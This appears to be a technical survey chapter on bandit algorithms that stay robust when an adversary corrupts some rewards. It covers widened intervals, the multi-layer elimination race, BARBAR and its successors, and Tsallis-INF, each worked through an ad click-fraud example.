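The adversary can change the sum of an arm's n observed rewards by at most C, so it can change their average by at most C/n, which is the new term. The old term covers the distance between the average of the true rewards and the arm's true mean. With probability at least 1 − δ, every widened interval therefore contains its arm's true mean throughout the run, whatever the adversary does within its limit.

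As on clean data, no worse arm's average can therefore exceed the best arm's by more than the sum of their confidence widths, so the algorithm keeps the best arm.

As before, a worse arm with gap Δ drops out once four widths are less than Δ, which holds when both parts of the width are below Δ/8. The chance part √(L/n) falls below Δ/8 after 64L/Δ² pulls, and the corruption part C/n after 8C/Δ pulls. The learner therefore pulls the arm at most about 64L/Δ² + 8C/Δ times. Each pull loses Δ, so the regret from each worse arm is of order L/Δ + C.

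The original theorem is weaker. Lykouris and colleagues bound the number of pulls by (36L + 6C)/Δ², so their regret bound is

order Σ (log(KT/δ) + C)/Δ, summed over the worse arms.

Their calculation treats corruption as if it faded as slowly as noise. The learner needs four times as many pulls to halve the effect of noise on an average, but only twice as many to halve the effect of a fixed amount of corruption. So C/Δ pulls, rather than C/Δ², are enough to reduce the effect of corruption to the scale of the gap. In the example with C = 190, the corruption part of the bound falls from 114,000 pulls to 15,200. Lykouris and colleagues mention in passing that C can replace C/Δ, and Wang and colleagues later published the proof. With K arms, corruption adds regret of order KC in total. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for realised regret, measured on either true or corrupted rewards,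 because switching between them adds at most 2C.

With C = 190, the attack on the two ads fails. After 317 showings of each, the weaker ad leads by 0.5, but the learner now requires a lead of 1.7 before it drops anything. The adversary has used up its budget by then, so honest clicks start to restore the better ad's average. The learner drops the weaker ad after about 17,500 showings of each, and its regret is about 1,750 clicks instead of nearly 100,000.

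However, 190 is the expected total change in that attack, and in some runs the total would be slightly higher. To cover every run, an operator should set C to 317, the number of showings the adversary corrupts. Setting C too low removes the guarantee, and Wang and colleagues warn that regret can then become proportional to T. The algorithm may not fail immediately. With C set to 190, an adversary who keeps the better ad's reward at 0 would need about 1,430 showings and 860 units of change to make the algorithm drop that ad.

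The wider intervals increase regret even when the data are clean. With C = 190 and no attack, the learner needs about 14,500 showings of each ad to drop the weaker one, compared with 7,900 for the plain version, and regret rises from 790 to about 1,450. That increase may be worth the protection, but an operator who expects up to 1% of a million page views to be false would have to set C to 10,000. Even if no false records came, the learner would then show each ad about 244,000 times before dropping the weaker one, and lose about 24,400 clicks.

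### A fast copy and a slow copy

To avoid this drawback on clean data, Lykouris and colleagues run two copies of active arm elimination side by side. The fast copy uses ordinary confidence widths and settles on an arm quickly. The slow copy handles only a small random share of the rounds, so it encounters little of the corruption and can correct the fast copy if an adversary has misled it.

Each copy has its own averages, pull counts and list of active arms. In every round, the learner does the following:

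1. It picks the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise.
2. The chosen copy pulls whichever of its active arms it has pulled least, and updates its own records.
3. The copy drops any arm whose interval falls below another's. If the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy must drop it too, but the fast copy's decisions do not bind the slow one.
4. If the fast copy has no arms left when its turn comes, the learner pulls any arm that is still active in the slow copy.

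The last rule lets the learner recover from a successful attack. Suppose the adversary causes the fast copy to drop the better ad. The fast copy then shows the weaker ad until the slow copy rules it out. At that point the fast copy has no ads left, so the learner shows the better ad from the slow copy's list.

Both copies use the slightly larger logarithm L′ = log(8KT/δ), which is about 21.2 in the example. The fast copy's width is √(L′/n), and the slow copy's is √(L′/n) + 2L′/n. The extra term 2L′/n allows for 2L′, or about 42, units of corruption, regardless of C.

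This small allowance is enough because the slow copy runs in each round with probability only 1/C. The adversary's changes total at most C, so on average the slow copy is exposed to at most one unit of corruption. A guarantee for a single run needs more than this average, because unlucky draws could expose the copy to more corruption. The usual calculation for independent rounds does not apply, because the adversary sees what happened in earlier rounds and can use it to choose its next change.

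Lykouris and colleagues deal with this by using the next draw, the one thing the adversary cannot influence. Suppose the adversary changes by an amount c the reward of the arm that the slow copy would play next. The slow copy receives this corruption with probability 1/C, so it receives c/C on average. The difference between the corruption it actually receives and this average has an expected value of zero, given everything that has happened so far, however the adversary chose c. The running total of these differences is a martingale, the mathematical model of a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The adversary can choose c after seeing earlier results, just as a gambler can change the stakes, but the expected total remains zero.

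It remains to limit how far the total can stray above zero. A Bernstein-type inequality for martingales does this using the largest possible step and the sum of the variances of the steps. No step exceeds 1, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. The variance of each step is at most 2c/C, and the changes c add up to at most C, so the variances sum to at most 2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total then stays below ln(1/δ) + 2. Adding back the average of at most one unit gives the result:

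corruption met by the slow copy ≤ ln(1/δ) + 3

For δ = 0.01 this is about 7.6 units, whether C is 190 or 10,000. In the full proof, this step gets only a quarter of the failure probability, which raises it to about 9 units, still far below the allowance of 42. This margin gives some protection against a poor estimate of C. If the actual corruption were ten times the C the operator entered, the same inequality would limit the slow copy's share to about 30 units.

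The argument for widened intervals now applies to the slow copy, with 2L′ in place of C. The slow copy keeps the best arm and drops each worse arm after order log(KT/δ)/Δ² of its own pulls. On clean data, each copy therefore has the regret of an ordinary elimination algorithm, and with probability at least 1 − δ the pair together have realised regret of

order Σ log(KT/δ)/Δ.

Under corruption of up to C, the fast copy may keep pulling a worse arm until the slow copy rules it out. Between two turns of the slow copy, the fast copy has about C turns on average, and with high probability never more than order C·log(KT/δ). The slow copy may also be rotating through all K arms while the fast copy pulls the bad arm every time, which adds a factor of K. Multiplying these factors by the slow copy's pulls and by Δ gives a realised regret, on corrupted rewards, of

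order K·C·Σ (log(KT/δ))²/Δ.

A bound of the same order holds for true rewards. The guarantee depends on the adversary not seeing the draw, because a strong adversary could wait for the slow copy's turns and use its whole corruption budget on them.

Corruption raises this bound so much that the guarantee is useless in the two-ad example. With C = 190, the slow copy gets only about 5,300 of the million page views. It needs about 20,000 to rule out the weaker ad, which would take until about round 3.8 million. An adversary can mislead the fast copy with about 94 units of corruption by making the better ad look worse and the weaker one look better, and the platform then loses almost as much as with no protection. The pair does help over a longer run of 100 million page views, where the slow copy would correct the mistake after about 4.7 million and the platform would lose about 470,000 clicks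 instead of nearly 10 million.

The table shows the approximate regret on true rewards, in clicks, for the original horizon of one million.

| Algorithm | Clean data | Early attack of up to 190 units |
|---|---|---|
| Plain elimination | 790 | 100,000 |
| Widened intervals, C = 190 | 1,450 | 1,750 |
| Widened intervals, C = 10,000 | 24,400 | 24,600 |
| Fast and slow copies, C = 190 | 1,110 | 99,700 |
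| Fast and slow copies, C = 10,000 | 850 | 100,000 |

Widened intervals are clearly the better choice for an operator with a small, reliable limit on the corruption. The fast and slow copies suit a platform that must allow for a large C but expects most runs to be clean, provided the runs are long enough for the slow copy to finish. Both methods require a value of C at the start. Lykouris and colleagues remove this requirement by running many copies at different speeds.

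## The algorithm of Lykouris et al. for an unknown corruption level

The two-copy algorithm needs to know C because C determines how often the slow copy runs. Lykouris et al. remove this requirement by running about log₂ T copies, each half as often as the one before, so that some copy is slow enough whatever the value of C. They call the copies layers and the whole algorithm the Multi-layer Active Arm Elimination Race. The fast layers finish first and determine most of the early choices, which the slower layers later confirm or correct.

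### One round of the race

With a million page views there are about 20 layers. Each has its own list of active arms, and its own average and pull count for every arm. In every round, the learner does the following:

1. It draws a layer. Layer ℓ comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), and the tiny probability left over goes to layer 1.
2. If that layer has any active arms, the learner pulls the one that the layer has pulled least, and adds the reward to that layer's records only.
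3. It drops any arm whose interval in that layer lies entirely below another active arm's. The arm leaves the lists of that layer and of all faster layers, but slower layers keep it.
4. If the layer drawn in step 1 has no active arms, the learner finds the fastest layer that still has some and pulls any arm on its list. This reward goes into no layer's records.

Every layer uses the same confidence width:

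width = √(Λ/n) + Λ/n, where Λ = log(4KT·log T/δ)

As in the slow copy, the second term allows for some corruption, here Λ units. Lykouris et al. reverse the inequality in their prose description of step 3, which would drop arms whose intervals still overlap, but their formal listing is correct.

Lykouris and colleagues call the rule in step 3 global elimination. Eliminations carry over only from slower layers to faster ones, because a slower layer receives a smaller share of the corruption. The lists are therefore nested, so every arm on layer 1's list is also on layer 2's, and so on. Step 4 always finds an arm because the slowest layer's list is never empty. No other layer can remove arms from that list, and the slowest layer cannot eliminate its own last arm, because an elimination needs a better arm to compare with.

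Leaving the rewards from step 4 out of the records is also important. Layer 1 takes half of all rounds, so if its list were empty and the learner recorded the rewards from those rounds under a slow layer, that layer would receive far more than its share of the corruption.

### A run with 190 units of corruption

The two ads from before have click rates of 60% and 50%. With a million page views and δ = 0.01, Λ is about 23.5. The adversary has 190 units. On clean data, a layer drops the weaker ad after showing each ad about 10,300 times. The last column of the table gives the round in which this happens.

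| Layer | Share of rounds | Most corruption it receives on average | Drops the weaker ad, on clean data, around round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 95 | 41,000 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 48 | 83,000 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 12 | 330,000 |
| 7 | 1/128 | 1.5 | 2.6 million |
| 8 | 1/256 | 0.7 | 5.3 million |

Layer 8 is the first tolerant layer in the proof because 2⁸ = 256 is the first power of two above 190. The layer therefore receives less than one unit of corruption on average.

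The proof assumes nothing about layers 1 to 7, so it has to allow for the following case. Early in the run, the adversary gets layer 7 to drop the better ad, and global elimination removes that ad from layers 1 to 6 as well. These seven layers handle 127 of every 128 rounds, so the platform shows the weaker ad almost all the time. Layer 8 still has both ads on its list and shows them in turn, about once every 256 rounds. Once its records are enough to tell the two apart, it drops the weaker ad. Global elimination then removes that ad from layers 1 to 7, which leaves their lists empty. From then on, whenever the learner draws one of those layers, step 4 sends it to layer 8's list, which contains only the better ad.

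This correction would come too late in a run of a million page views, since layer 8 needs 5.3 million. In a run of 100 million, where Λ rises to about 28.4, the correction would come after about 6.4 million views. The platform would then lose about 640,000 clicks instead of nearly 10 million.

In this example, 190 units are too few to make any layer drop the better ad. The smallest attack that can do so targets layer 1. Whenever that layer is due to show the better ad, the adversary prevents a click, and whenever it is due to show the weaker ad, the adversary ensures one. Layer 1 then drops the better ad after about 175 showings of each. But the adversary cannot see which layer the learner will draw, so half of its changes fall in rounds that go to other layers, and the attack takes about 390 units. Making layer 2 drop the better ad as well would take about 770, and the amount doubles with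 each further layer. An attack of 190 units only delays the eliminations. The platform loses fewer than 400 clicks to it, on top of the roughly 6,700 that the race loses on clean data.

With 390 units, layer 1 does settle on the weaker ad after about 700 rounds. Layer 2 drops that ad around round 97,000, which empties layer 1's list, and from then on the learner shows the better ad in layer 1's turns. The total loss is about 11,000 clicks, compared with nearly 100,000 for plain elimination. For this attack, the proof relies on layer 9 to correct the error, and layer 9 needs more than 10 million rounds. The algorithm therefore does much better in this example than the proof guarantees.

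### Deriving the regret bound

Theorem 3 of Lykouris and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the realised regret on corrupted rewards is of

order Σ [K·C·log(KT/δ) + log T]·log(KT/δ)/Δ, summed over the worse arms.

The term with log T comes from the tolerant layers, those with 2^ℓ ≥ C. Each runs so rarely that it receives at most one unit of corruption on average. By the martingale argument for the slow copy, it receives at most ln(2·log T/δ) + 3 units with high probability. In the example that is about 11 units, well below the 23.5 that the width allows for. The argument for widened intervals then applies to each tolerant layer, with Λ in place of C. The layer keeps the best arm and drops a worse arm after order log(KT/δ)/Δ² pulls, which adds regret of order log(KT/δ)/Δ. There are at most log T such layers, and each needs its own samples.

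This is the extra logarithm in the race's regret, which is present even when C = 0. In the two-ad example, the five fastest layers each lose about 1,030 clicks before they drop the weaker ad. The other layers together get one round in 32 and have not dropped either ad when the run ends. Plain elimination loses 790 clicks in total.

The term with C comes from the faster layers, those with 2^ℓ < C. The proof also prints this inequality the wrong way round. An adversary may have completely corrupted these layers' estimates, so the proof doesn't use them. It only bounds how long these layers can keep pulling a given worse arm before the first tolerant layer removes it from their lists. The proof then follows the one for two copies, with the first tolerant layer in the role of the slow copy. That layer's rotation through up to K arms again gives the factor K, and its longest waits between turns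 give the second logarithm. The factor C comes from its average wait of 2^ℓ rounds, which is less than 2C. Because the average wait doubles from one layer to the next, not knowing C adds at most a factor of 2 here.

The faster layers therefore add regret of order K·C·(log(KT/δ))²/Δ for each worse arm. Random variation in the rewards adds at most a term of the same order.

Two of these steps are looser than necessary. Lykouris and colleagues remove the second logarithm for pseudo-regret, where only the average wait matters. It can also be removed from the high-probability bound, because long and short waits largely cancel out over many turns. The chance that a layer gets fewer than half its expected turns shrinks exponentially with the expected number, which here is at least of order log(KT/δ). The sum over arms is also loose, because it counts each worse arm as though the faster layers pulled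 it in every round, when they can pull only one arm per round.

### Corruption counted arm by arm

Theorem 6 refines the bound by using a separate corruption total for each arm. In the term for a worse arm a, it replaces C with the larger of C(a) and C(a*), where a* is the best arm. Lykouris and colleagues justify this by noting that the proof compares each arm only with the best one.

With three or more arms, this reasoning appears to miss a case. Suppose ad A is the best, ad B is slightly worse, and bots inflate the clicks on a poor ad D. The bots stop as soon as D's inflated clicks have led some of the faster layers to eliminate A but not B. After enough honest clicks, those layers eliminate D too, and they then show B until a slower layer rules it out. How long this takes depends on how many layers the bots misled, and therefore on how much they changed D's rewards, although they never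 changed the rewards of A or B. An operator with more than two arms should rely on the version with the total C.

### Tiny gaps and true rewards

The bound grows without limit as a gap shrinks, and it is infinite for two equally good arms. But an arm with a small gap Δ adds at most ΔT to the pseudo-regret, however often the learner pulls it, and this is no more than √T when Δ is at most 1/√T. With a million page views, showing an ad with a gap of 0.001 loses at most 1,000 clicks on average.

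Realised regret needs more care, because its benchmark is the arm that turned out best. Even if two ads have the same click rate, one will probably finish ahead by luck, and the expected lead is of order √T. For very small gaps, Lykouris and colleagues therefore replace 1/Δ with √T in bounds on realised regret. In bounds on pseudo-regret, they replace it with ΔT.

A bound of the same order holds for true rewards, because Theorem 3 already contains a multiple of C.

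### A fallback for heavy corruption

If corruption is very heavy, the bound in Theorem 3 exceeds the number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing. Exp3's guarantee on corrupted rewards still holds. Lykouris and colleagues sketch a way to add some protection of this kind by replacing the slowest layers with SAPO ("Stochastic and Adversarial Pseudo-Optimal"). *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (Auer and Chiang, 2016) presents SAPO, which is designed for data that may be entirely random or entirely adversarial.

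SAPO starts as an elimination algorithm, but it keeps checking the arms it has dropped. When it drops an arm, it records the arm's average and an estimate of its gap. It then pulls the arm occasionally in a series of test phases. If the arm earns much more than its recorded average, SAPO raises an alarm and halves the length of the next phase (down to a fixed minimum). If a phase ends without an alarm, the next one is twice as long. The expected number of pulls is the same in every phase, so a dropped arm gets only order log T further pulls.

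With so few pulls, each test is unreliable. If the arm is random, up to 21% of phases may raise a false alarm. If it is not, a test may miss up to 4% of the changes it should detect. SAPO therefore switches permanently to Exp3.P, a version of Exp3 whose regret bound holds with high probability, only after order log(T/δ) alarms on one arm.

Without the rule on phase lengths, this delay would cause large regret. While a dropped arm performs badly, the learner does better than it would by always pulling that arm, so its regret against that arm is negative. SAPO allows a long phase only after the learner has built up this negative regret, which then offsets the loss from slow detection if the arm later becomes the best. It offsets the loss on average but not in every run, so Auer and Chiang's adversarial bound, K√(T log T) up to constants, applies only to pseudo-regret.

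In the combined algorithm, the operator picks a number a between 0 and 1/2. SAPO replaces layer a·log₂ T, which runs with probability T^(−a), and there are no slower layers. If C is at most T^a, SAPO receives so little corruption that its data look random, and the guarantee of the race holds. If C is larger, SAPO's own pseudo-regret is still of order √T. The faster layers run up to T^a times as often as SAPO and follow its eliminations, so the total pseudo-regret is of order T^(1/2+a), ignoring logarithms.

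A larger a preserves the race's guarantee under more corruption but also raises the fallback. With a million page views, a = 0.25 keeps the guarantee only up to 32 units of corruption and gives a fallback of about 32,000 clicks. Raising the threshold to 190 units requires a = 0.38, which raises the fallback to 190,000 clicks, or 19% of all page views. In their sketch, Lykouris and colleagues do not specify what the faster layers should do once SAPO has switched to Exp3.P and no longer eliminates arms.

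### The price of not knowing C

The race does not require an estimate of the corruption, and its guarantee bounds the realised regret with high probability. Like the guarantee for the two-copy version, this one depends on the adversary not seeing the draw.

The main drawback is that the bound multiplies C by K·Σ 1/Δ. With ten ads and nine gaps of 0.2, this factor is 450, so each altered click can add 450 lost clicks to the bound, before constants and logarithms. In the two-ad example with C = 190, the term with C is about 1.4 million clicks, ignoring constants, although the platform cannot lose more than about 100,000. The bound becomes informative only in runs of about 20 million page views or more.

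Gupta and colleagues state the algorithm's regret bound as order KC times the usual bound for clean data. They illustrate the effect of this factor with gaps of √(K/T), for which the bound becomes K^1.5·C·√T. This example overstates the harm, because if every gap is that small, pulling a wrong arm in every round loses only √(KT) in true expected reward, with or without corruption. The weakness shows up with larger gaps, where each wrong pull loses more.

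Better analysis can remove logarithms, but the factor C/Δ comes from the algorithm's design. The adversary needs about the same amount of corruption to mislead layer 1 whether the gap is 0.1 or 0.01, because the false lead it creates is much larger than either gap. The time a slower layer needs to correct the mistake grows with 1/Δ². Each wrong pull loses Δ, so in a long enough run the same attack causes about ten times as much loss at the smaller gap. If the adversary doubles its corruption, it can mislead one more layer, and the correction takes twice as long.

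With widened intervals, each worse arm adds regret of order C instead of C/Δ, but Lykouris and colleagues point out that this improvement does not carry over to the race. The race's tolerant layers receive hardly any corruption, and C enters the bound through the time the faster layers must wait for them. An operator with a reliable limit of 190 units would lose about 1,750 clicks under the early attack with widened intervals, compared with about 7,000 with the race. If the limit is wrong, however, only the race keeps its guarantee.

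*Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (2023) applies the layers to a harder problem, in which the arms form a continuous range, such as all possible prices, and similar arms have similar rewards. Each layer eliminates regions of arms instead of single arms.

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) extends the race to problems where each choice also affects the situation the learner faces next. In these problems, a slow layer that makes its own choices from the start may never reach the situations in which the fast layers go wrong, so it cannot correct them. The learner may therefore switch from a fast layer to a slower one partway through a sequence of choices, so that the slower layer can collect data in situations the faster one has reached. The regret bound still multiplies C by the clean-data rate and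 adds a term in C². *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) states that this bound is informative only when C is below √T.

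## Algorithms that add the cost of corruption instead of multiplying it

When a fast layer of the race wrongly drops an arm, the learner has to wait for a slower layer to correct the mistake, and this wait multiplies the corruption by 1/Δ. Gupta and colleagues avoid the wait with BARBAR ("Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse"), an algorithm that never drops an arm. If an arm looks bad, the learner pulls it less often but keeps measuring it, so a false record cannot exclude the arm for good.

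### How BARBAR works

BARBAR divides the run into epochs of growing length. It starts by setting every arm's estimated gap to 1. In epoch m, the learner does the following:

1. For each arm, it plans n = λ/(estimated gap)² pulls, where the factor λ is of order log(K·log T/δ).
2. It adds up the planned pulls to get the length N of the epoch. In each round of the epoch, it draws an arm at random, with probability n/N.
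3. At the end, it divides each arm's total reward from this epoch by the planned n, which gives the arm's estimated mean.
4. It lowers each estimated mean by a sixteenth of the arm's old estimated gap, and takes the highest result as a benchmark.
5. It sets each arm's new estimated gap to the benchmark minus the arm's estimated mean, or to 2^(−m) if that is larger.

The learner then discards its records and keeps only the new estimated gaps. The minimum in step 5 limits each arm to at most λ·4^(m−1) planned pulls in epoch m. Without it, an arm with a tiny estimated gap would get an enormous number of pulls based on data from one epoch.

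Suppose two ads have a gap of Δ = 0.1 and the data are clean. In the first four epochs, the minimum is above 0.1, so both ads get the same number of showings. From the fifth epoch on, the weaker ad gets a little over 100λ showings per epoch, while the better ad gets 256λ, then 1,024λ, then 4,096λ. Showing the weaker ad therefore loses about λ/Δ clicks per epoch. There are at most log₂ T epochs, and λ also contains a logarithm, so the total loss is of order log² T/Δ. Plain elimination has only one logarithm because it never shows the weaker ad again after dropping it.

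### Why the effect of corruption fades

Let C_m be the most that the adversary changes any single arm's total reward in epoch m. The adversary cannot see the draw, so if the learner pulls an arm with probability n/N, the rewards it observes from that arm contain on average at most C_m·n/N of this corruption. Step 3 divides by n, so the corruption changes the estimated mean by at most C_m/N on average, however rarely the learner pulls the arm. By the martingale argument for the slow copy, the error in a single run is, with high probability, at most 2C_m/N plus a sixteenth of the old estimated gap.

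Corruption from earlier epochs can do harm only through that last part. If false records have made an arm's gap look too large, the learner plans too few pulls to measure the arm precisely, and the next estimate is less accurate. Gupta and colleagues show that at most an eighth of the error passes from one epoch to the next. They track the accumulated error with a quantity that follows the rule

ρ_m = 2C_m/N_m + ρ_(m−1)/8

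After epoch m, an arm's estimated gap is at most 2(Δ + 2^(−m) + ρ_m) and at least Δ/2 − 3ρ_m − ¾·2^(−m).

These two limits bound the regret from a worse arm in a single epoch. If the arm's gap Δ is below 4/2^m, the cap on planned pulls keeps the loss to order λ/Δ. If the gap is larger and ρ_(m−1) is below Δ/32, the arm's estimated gap is at least Δ/32, and the loss is again of order λ/Δ. Corruption can cause many extra pulls only when ρ_(m−1) is at least Δ/32. In that case the gap is at most 32ρ_(m−1), so each extra pull loses at most that much.

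It remains to follow the corruption of one epoch s through the rest of the run. That epoch has at least λ·4^(s−1) rounds, and in the next one an arm gets at most four times as many planned pulls, so the extra loss on the arm is at most a constant times C_s. In each later epoch, the cap on pulls grows fourfold while the weight of the old corruption shrinks eightfold. The extra loss therefore halves from epoch to epoch, and the sum stays below twice its first term. Each of the K arms can lose this much, so with probability at least 1 − δ the pseudo-regret on true rewards is of

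order K·C + Σ log T·log(K·log T/δ)/Δ, summed over the worse arms.

In the earlier example of two ads with C = 190, the corruption term is 1.4 million clicks for the race and 380 for BARBAR, ignoring constants (which are large for BARBAR). With ten ads and gaps of 0.2, each unit of corruption adds 10 to BARBAR's bound, again ignoring constants, and 450 times a squared logarithm to the race's. Gaps of 0.02 would raise the 450 to 4,500 and leave BARBAR's 10 unchanged.

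Gupta and colleagues illustrate the improvement with gaps of √(K/T), where regret on clean data is of order √(KT). Corruption of up to √(T/K) then adds at most about √(KT) to the bound, so the regret stays of the same order. With ten ads and a million page views, this corresponds to 316 units of corruption and a regret of about 3,200 clicks. No learner can lose more than that when the gaps are so small, so the improvement matters more when they are larger.

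### How an adversary can still cost BARBAR K times C

The factor K is a weakness of BARBAR itself, not a result of loose analysis. Gupta and colleagues prove this with an example in which one arm always gives reward 1 and the others always give 0. On clean data, the learner soon estimates the gaps of the zero-reward arms at about 0.94, so it pulls each of them only slightly more than λ times per epoch. In a late epoch, nearly all pulls go to the best arm.

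Now the adversary sets the best arm's reward to 0 throughout a late epoch of C rounds, using C units of corruption. Because the learner has discarded its older records, all arms look equally good, and every estimated gap drops to the minimum. The learner therefore plans about 4C pulls of each arm in the next epoch, including the worthless ones. With ten arms, that epoch is about 40 times as long as the corrupted one, and the learner loses about 36C in it. The loss is this large because the adversary controls the length of the next epoch.

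Gupta and colleagues could remove the factor K only with extra assumptions. One of their special cases covers the early attacks described above, where all the corruption comes in the first C rounds. The learner can then run active arm elimination and restart it at rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, even if it does not know C. In the example of two ads with click rates of 60% and 50%, each restart loses up to 790 clicks, and six of the restarts in a million page views leave enough time to drop the weaker ad. The learner loses about 5,600 clicks in total, compared with nearly 100,000 for plain elimination under the early attack. The method is simple, but an adversary can defeat it by waiting until after the last restart.

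### Removing the factor K

*Simple Combinatorial Algorithms for Combinatorial Bandits* (Xu and Li, 2021) removed the factor K without extra assumptions. Its algorithm, CBARBAR, lets an arm's estimated gap fall by at most half from one epoch to the next. It also gives some extra pulls to the arm that currently looks best. As a result, neither an arm's planned pulls nor the length of an epoch can more than quadruple from one epoch to the next. In the example with one good arm, a corrupted epoch would reduce the other arms' estimated gaps from 0.94 to 0.47, and each would get about four times its usual small number of pulls.

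The limit on epoch length also keeps the loss from corruption from growing with the number of arms affected. If corruption causes the learner to pull an arm too often, the arm's gap is at most about 8C_m/N_m, where N_m is the length of the corrupted epoch. The next epoch has at most 4N_m rounds in total, so the learner loses at most about 32C_m by pulling all such arms. The expected pseudo-regret on true rewards is of order C + Σ log T·log(KT)/Δ.

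BARBAT uses a different method to keep the adversary from stretching an epoch. Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, fix the length of every epoch in advance, so that each is between 4 and 4⅔ times as long as the one before. The learner plans pulls for most arms as BARBAR does, and gives all the remaining rounds to the arm that had the highest estimated mean in the previous epoch. The adversary can make the wrong arm look best, but doing so for an arm with gap Δ in an epoch of N rounds takes corruption of order ΔN. The learner then loses at most about 4⅔·ΔN in the next epoch, so its loss is again of order C.

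BARBAT also tightens its failure probability from epoch to epoch, so unlike CBARBAR it does not need to know the horizon T. Its expected pseudo-regret is of order

C + Σ log T·log(KT)/Δ + K·log(1/Δ_min)·log(K/Δ_min)/Δ_min, where Δ_min is the smallest gap.

Xu and Li solved the open problem of Gupta and colleagues four years before Hu and Chen presented BARBAT as its solution. Ghaffari and colleagues also removed the factor K in 2024, using fixed epoch lengths and one failure probability for all epochs. Their bound is of order C + K·log² T/Δ_min. Suppose there are a million page views and nine inferior ads, one with a gap of 0.02 and eight with gaps of 0.2. Ignoring constants, the part of the bound that does not depend on C is about 95,000 clicks for their algorithm and 32,000 for BARBAT. More than a third of BARBAT's figure comes from the last term of its bound, which Hu and Chen leave out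 of their comparison table.

Epochs suit platforms that update their learner only occasionally, since BARBAT changes its probabilities at most about 20 times in a million rounds. Hu and Chen also give a version for platforms that allow fewer updates, but its guarantee weakens quickly. With five updates, the bound multiplies C by about 5.6 and the usual stochastic term by about 1,000. In another version, several servers learn together and exchange their totals after each epoch, which divides each server's regret by the number of servers. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) takes BARBAR's rule, which pulls each arm according to its estimated gap, and applies it to problems in which choices affect later situations.

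### Tsallis-INF, an algorithm built for adversarial data

BARBAR and its successors start from an algorithm for random data and make it more robust. Exp3 already handles any data, but it learns too slowly when the data are random. Zimmert and Seldin found that a small change to this kind of algorithm removes most of that disadvantage.

Their algorithm, Tsallis-INF, works with losses, where the loss is 1 minus the reward. As Exp3 does with rewards, it divides each observed loss by the probability of the draw, then adds the result to that arm's estimated total loss L. In round t, the learner then chooses the probabilities p that minimise

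Σ p(a)·L(a) − (4/η)·Σ √p(a), with η = 2/√t.

The first sum favours the arms with the lowest estimated losses. The second, called the regulariser, rewards the learner for spreading its probability over several arms. The solution is

p(a) = 4/(η²·(L(a) − x)²),

where the number x makes the probabilities add up to 1. A few steps of Newton's method are enough to find x. (Tsallis entropy is the physicists' name for this type of regulariser, and INF stands for "Implicitly Normalized Forecaster".)

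As an arm's estimated loss grows, its weight falls exponentially in Exp3 but only with the inverse square here, which is the right rate for random data. After t rounds, an arm with gap Δ trails the best one by about Δt and is chosen with probability about 1/(Δ²t). Over T rounds, that adds up to log T/Δ² pulls, the same order as for the best stochastic algorithms. An ad with a gap of 0.1 would appear in about 0.1% of page views after 100,000 rounds. Other regularisers in this family can also reach the logarithmic rate, but Zimmert and Seldin show that they must be tuned to the unknown gaps.

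False records affect Tsallis-INF in proportion to their number. Suppose bots make the first 634 page views in the two-ad example and never click on the better ad, which gives a corruption level of about 380. The weaker ad then leads by about 317 clicks in the estimated totals. Honest visitors reduce this lead by 0.1 clicks per page view on average, so it disappears after about 3,200 more views, during which the platform loses at most about 320 clicks. This calculation is rough because the better ad's estimate is noisy while the learner rarely shows it, but it explains why corruption of C should lead to losses of order C.

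### Regret that limits itself

The proof for Tsallis-INF combines an upper and a lower bound on the same regret. Let R be the pseudo-regret on corrupted rewards, and p_t(a) the expected probability of pulling arm a in round t. The upper bound comes from the standard analysis of regularised algorithms and holds for any data. Leaving out smaller terms, it is

R ≤ c·Σ_t Σ_a √(p_t(a)/t), summed over the worse arms, for a constant c.

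If nothing more is known, this gives a regret of order √(KT). The lower bound uses the fact that most data are random. Every pull of a worse arm loses Δ(a) on average in true rewards, and the corruption can hide at most 2C of this loss, so

R ≥ Σ_t Σ_a Δ(a)·p_t(a) − 2C.

The two bounds restrict how often the learner can pull bad arms. Frequent pulls would raise the lower bound in proportion to the probabilities, but the upper bound only with their square root. To make use of this, take any θ between 0 and 1. The lower bound implies that θ·(R − ΣΣ Δ(a)·p_t(a) + 2C) is not negative, so adding it to R gives something at least as large as R. Applying the upper bound then leaves a sum of terms of the form

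2c·√(p/t) − θ·Δ·p,

plus 2θC. Whatever the value of p, each such term is at most c²/(θΔt). The sum of 1/t over the run is about log T, which gives

R ≤ A/θ + 2θC, where A = c²·Σ log T/Δ.

The learner does not use θ, so the proof can choose the value that gives the best bound. For small C, θ = 1 gives A + 2C. For larger C, θ = √(A/2C) gives a bound of order √(AC). Zimmert and Seldin call the lower bound a self-bounding constraint, and the result is a pseudo-regret on corrupted rewards of

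order Σ log T/Δ + √(C·Σ log T/Δ).

With ten ads, gaps of 0.2 and a million page views, Σ log T/Δ is about 620. Corruption of 10,000 units adds about 2,500 clicks to the regret, again ignoring constants. If the data are too corrupted for this bound to help, the same algorithm still keeps regret to at most 4√(KT) + 1, or about 12,600 clicks, without detecting the corruption or switching methods. A version with less noisy loss estimates lowers this limit to about 7,700.

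These figures count corrupted rewards. Converting the bound to true rewards adds at most 2C, so the total becomes order C + Σ log T/Δ, and the apparent advantage of √C over C disappears. Tsallis-INF still has one logarithm fewer than CBARBAR and BARBAT. *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (Masoudian and Seldin, 2021) reduces the logarithms further without changing the algorithm. In Ito's statement of the result, the log T factor in the term without corruption falls from 13.8 to about 8.4 in this example, and the corruption term falls from 2,500 clicks to about 1,200.

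The original proof requires a single best arm because it can leave only one arm out of the sums. Ito proved similar bounds for several equally good arms in another 2021 paper. A more lasting limitation is that the guarantee concerns pseudo-regret, which is an average over runs. Auer and Chiang proved that no algorithm with optimal pseudo-regret on random data can also have the best possible high-probability bound on adversarial data. BARBAR provides a guarantee for a single run, but Tsallis-INF does not.

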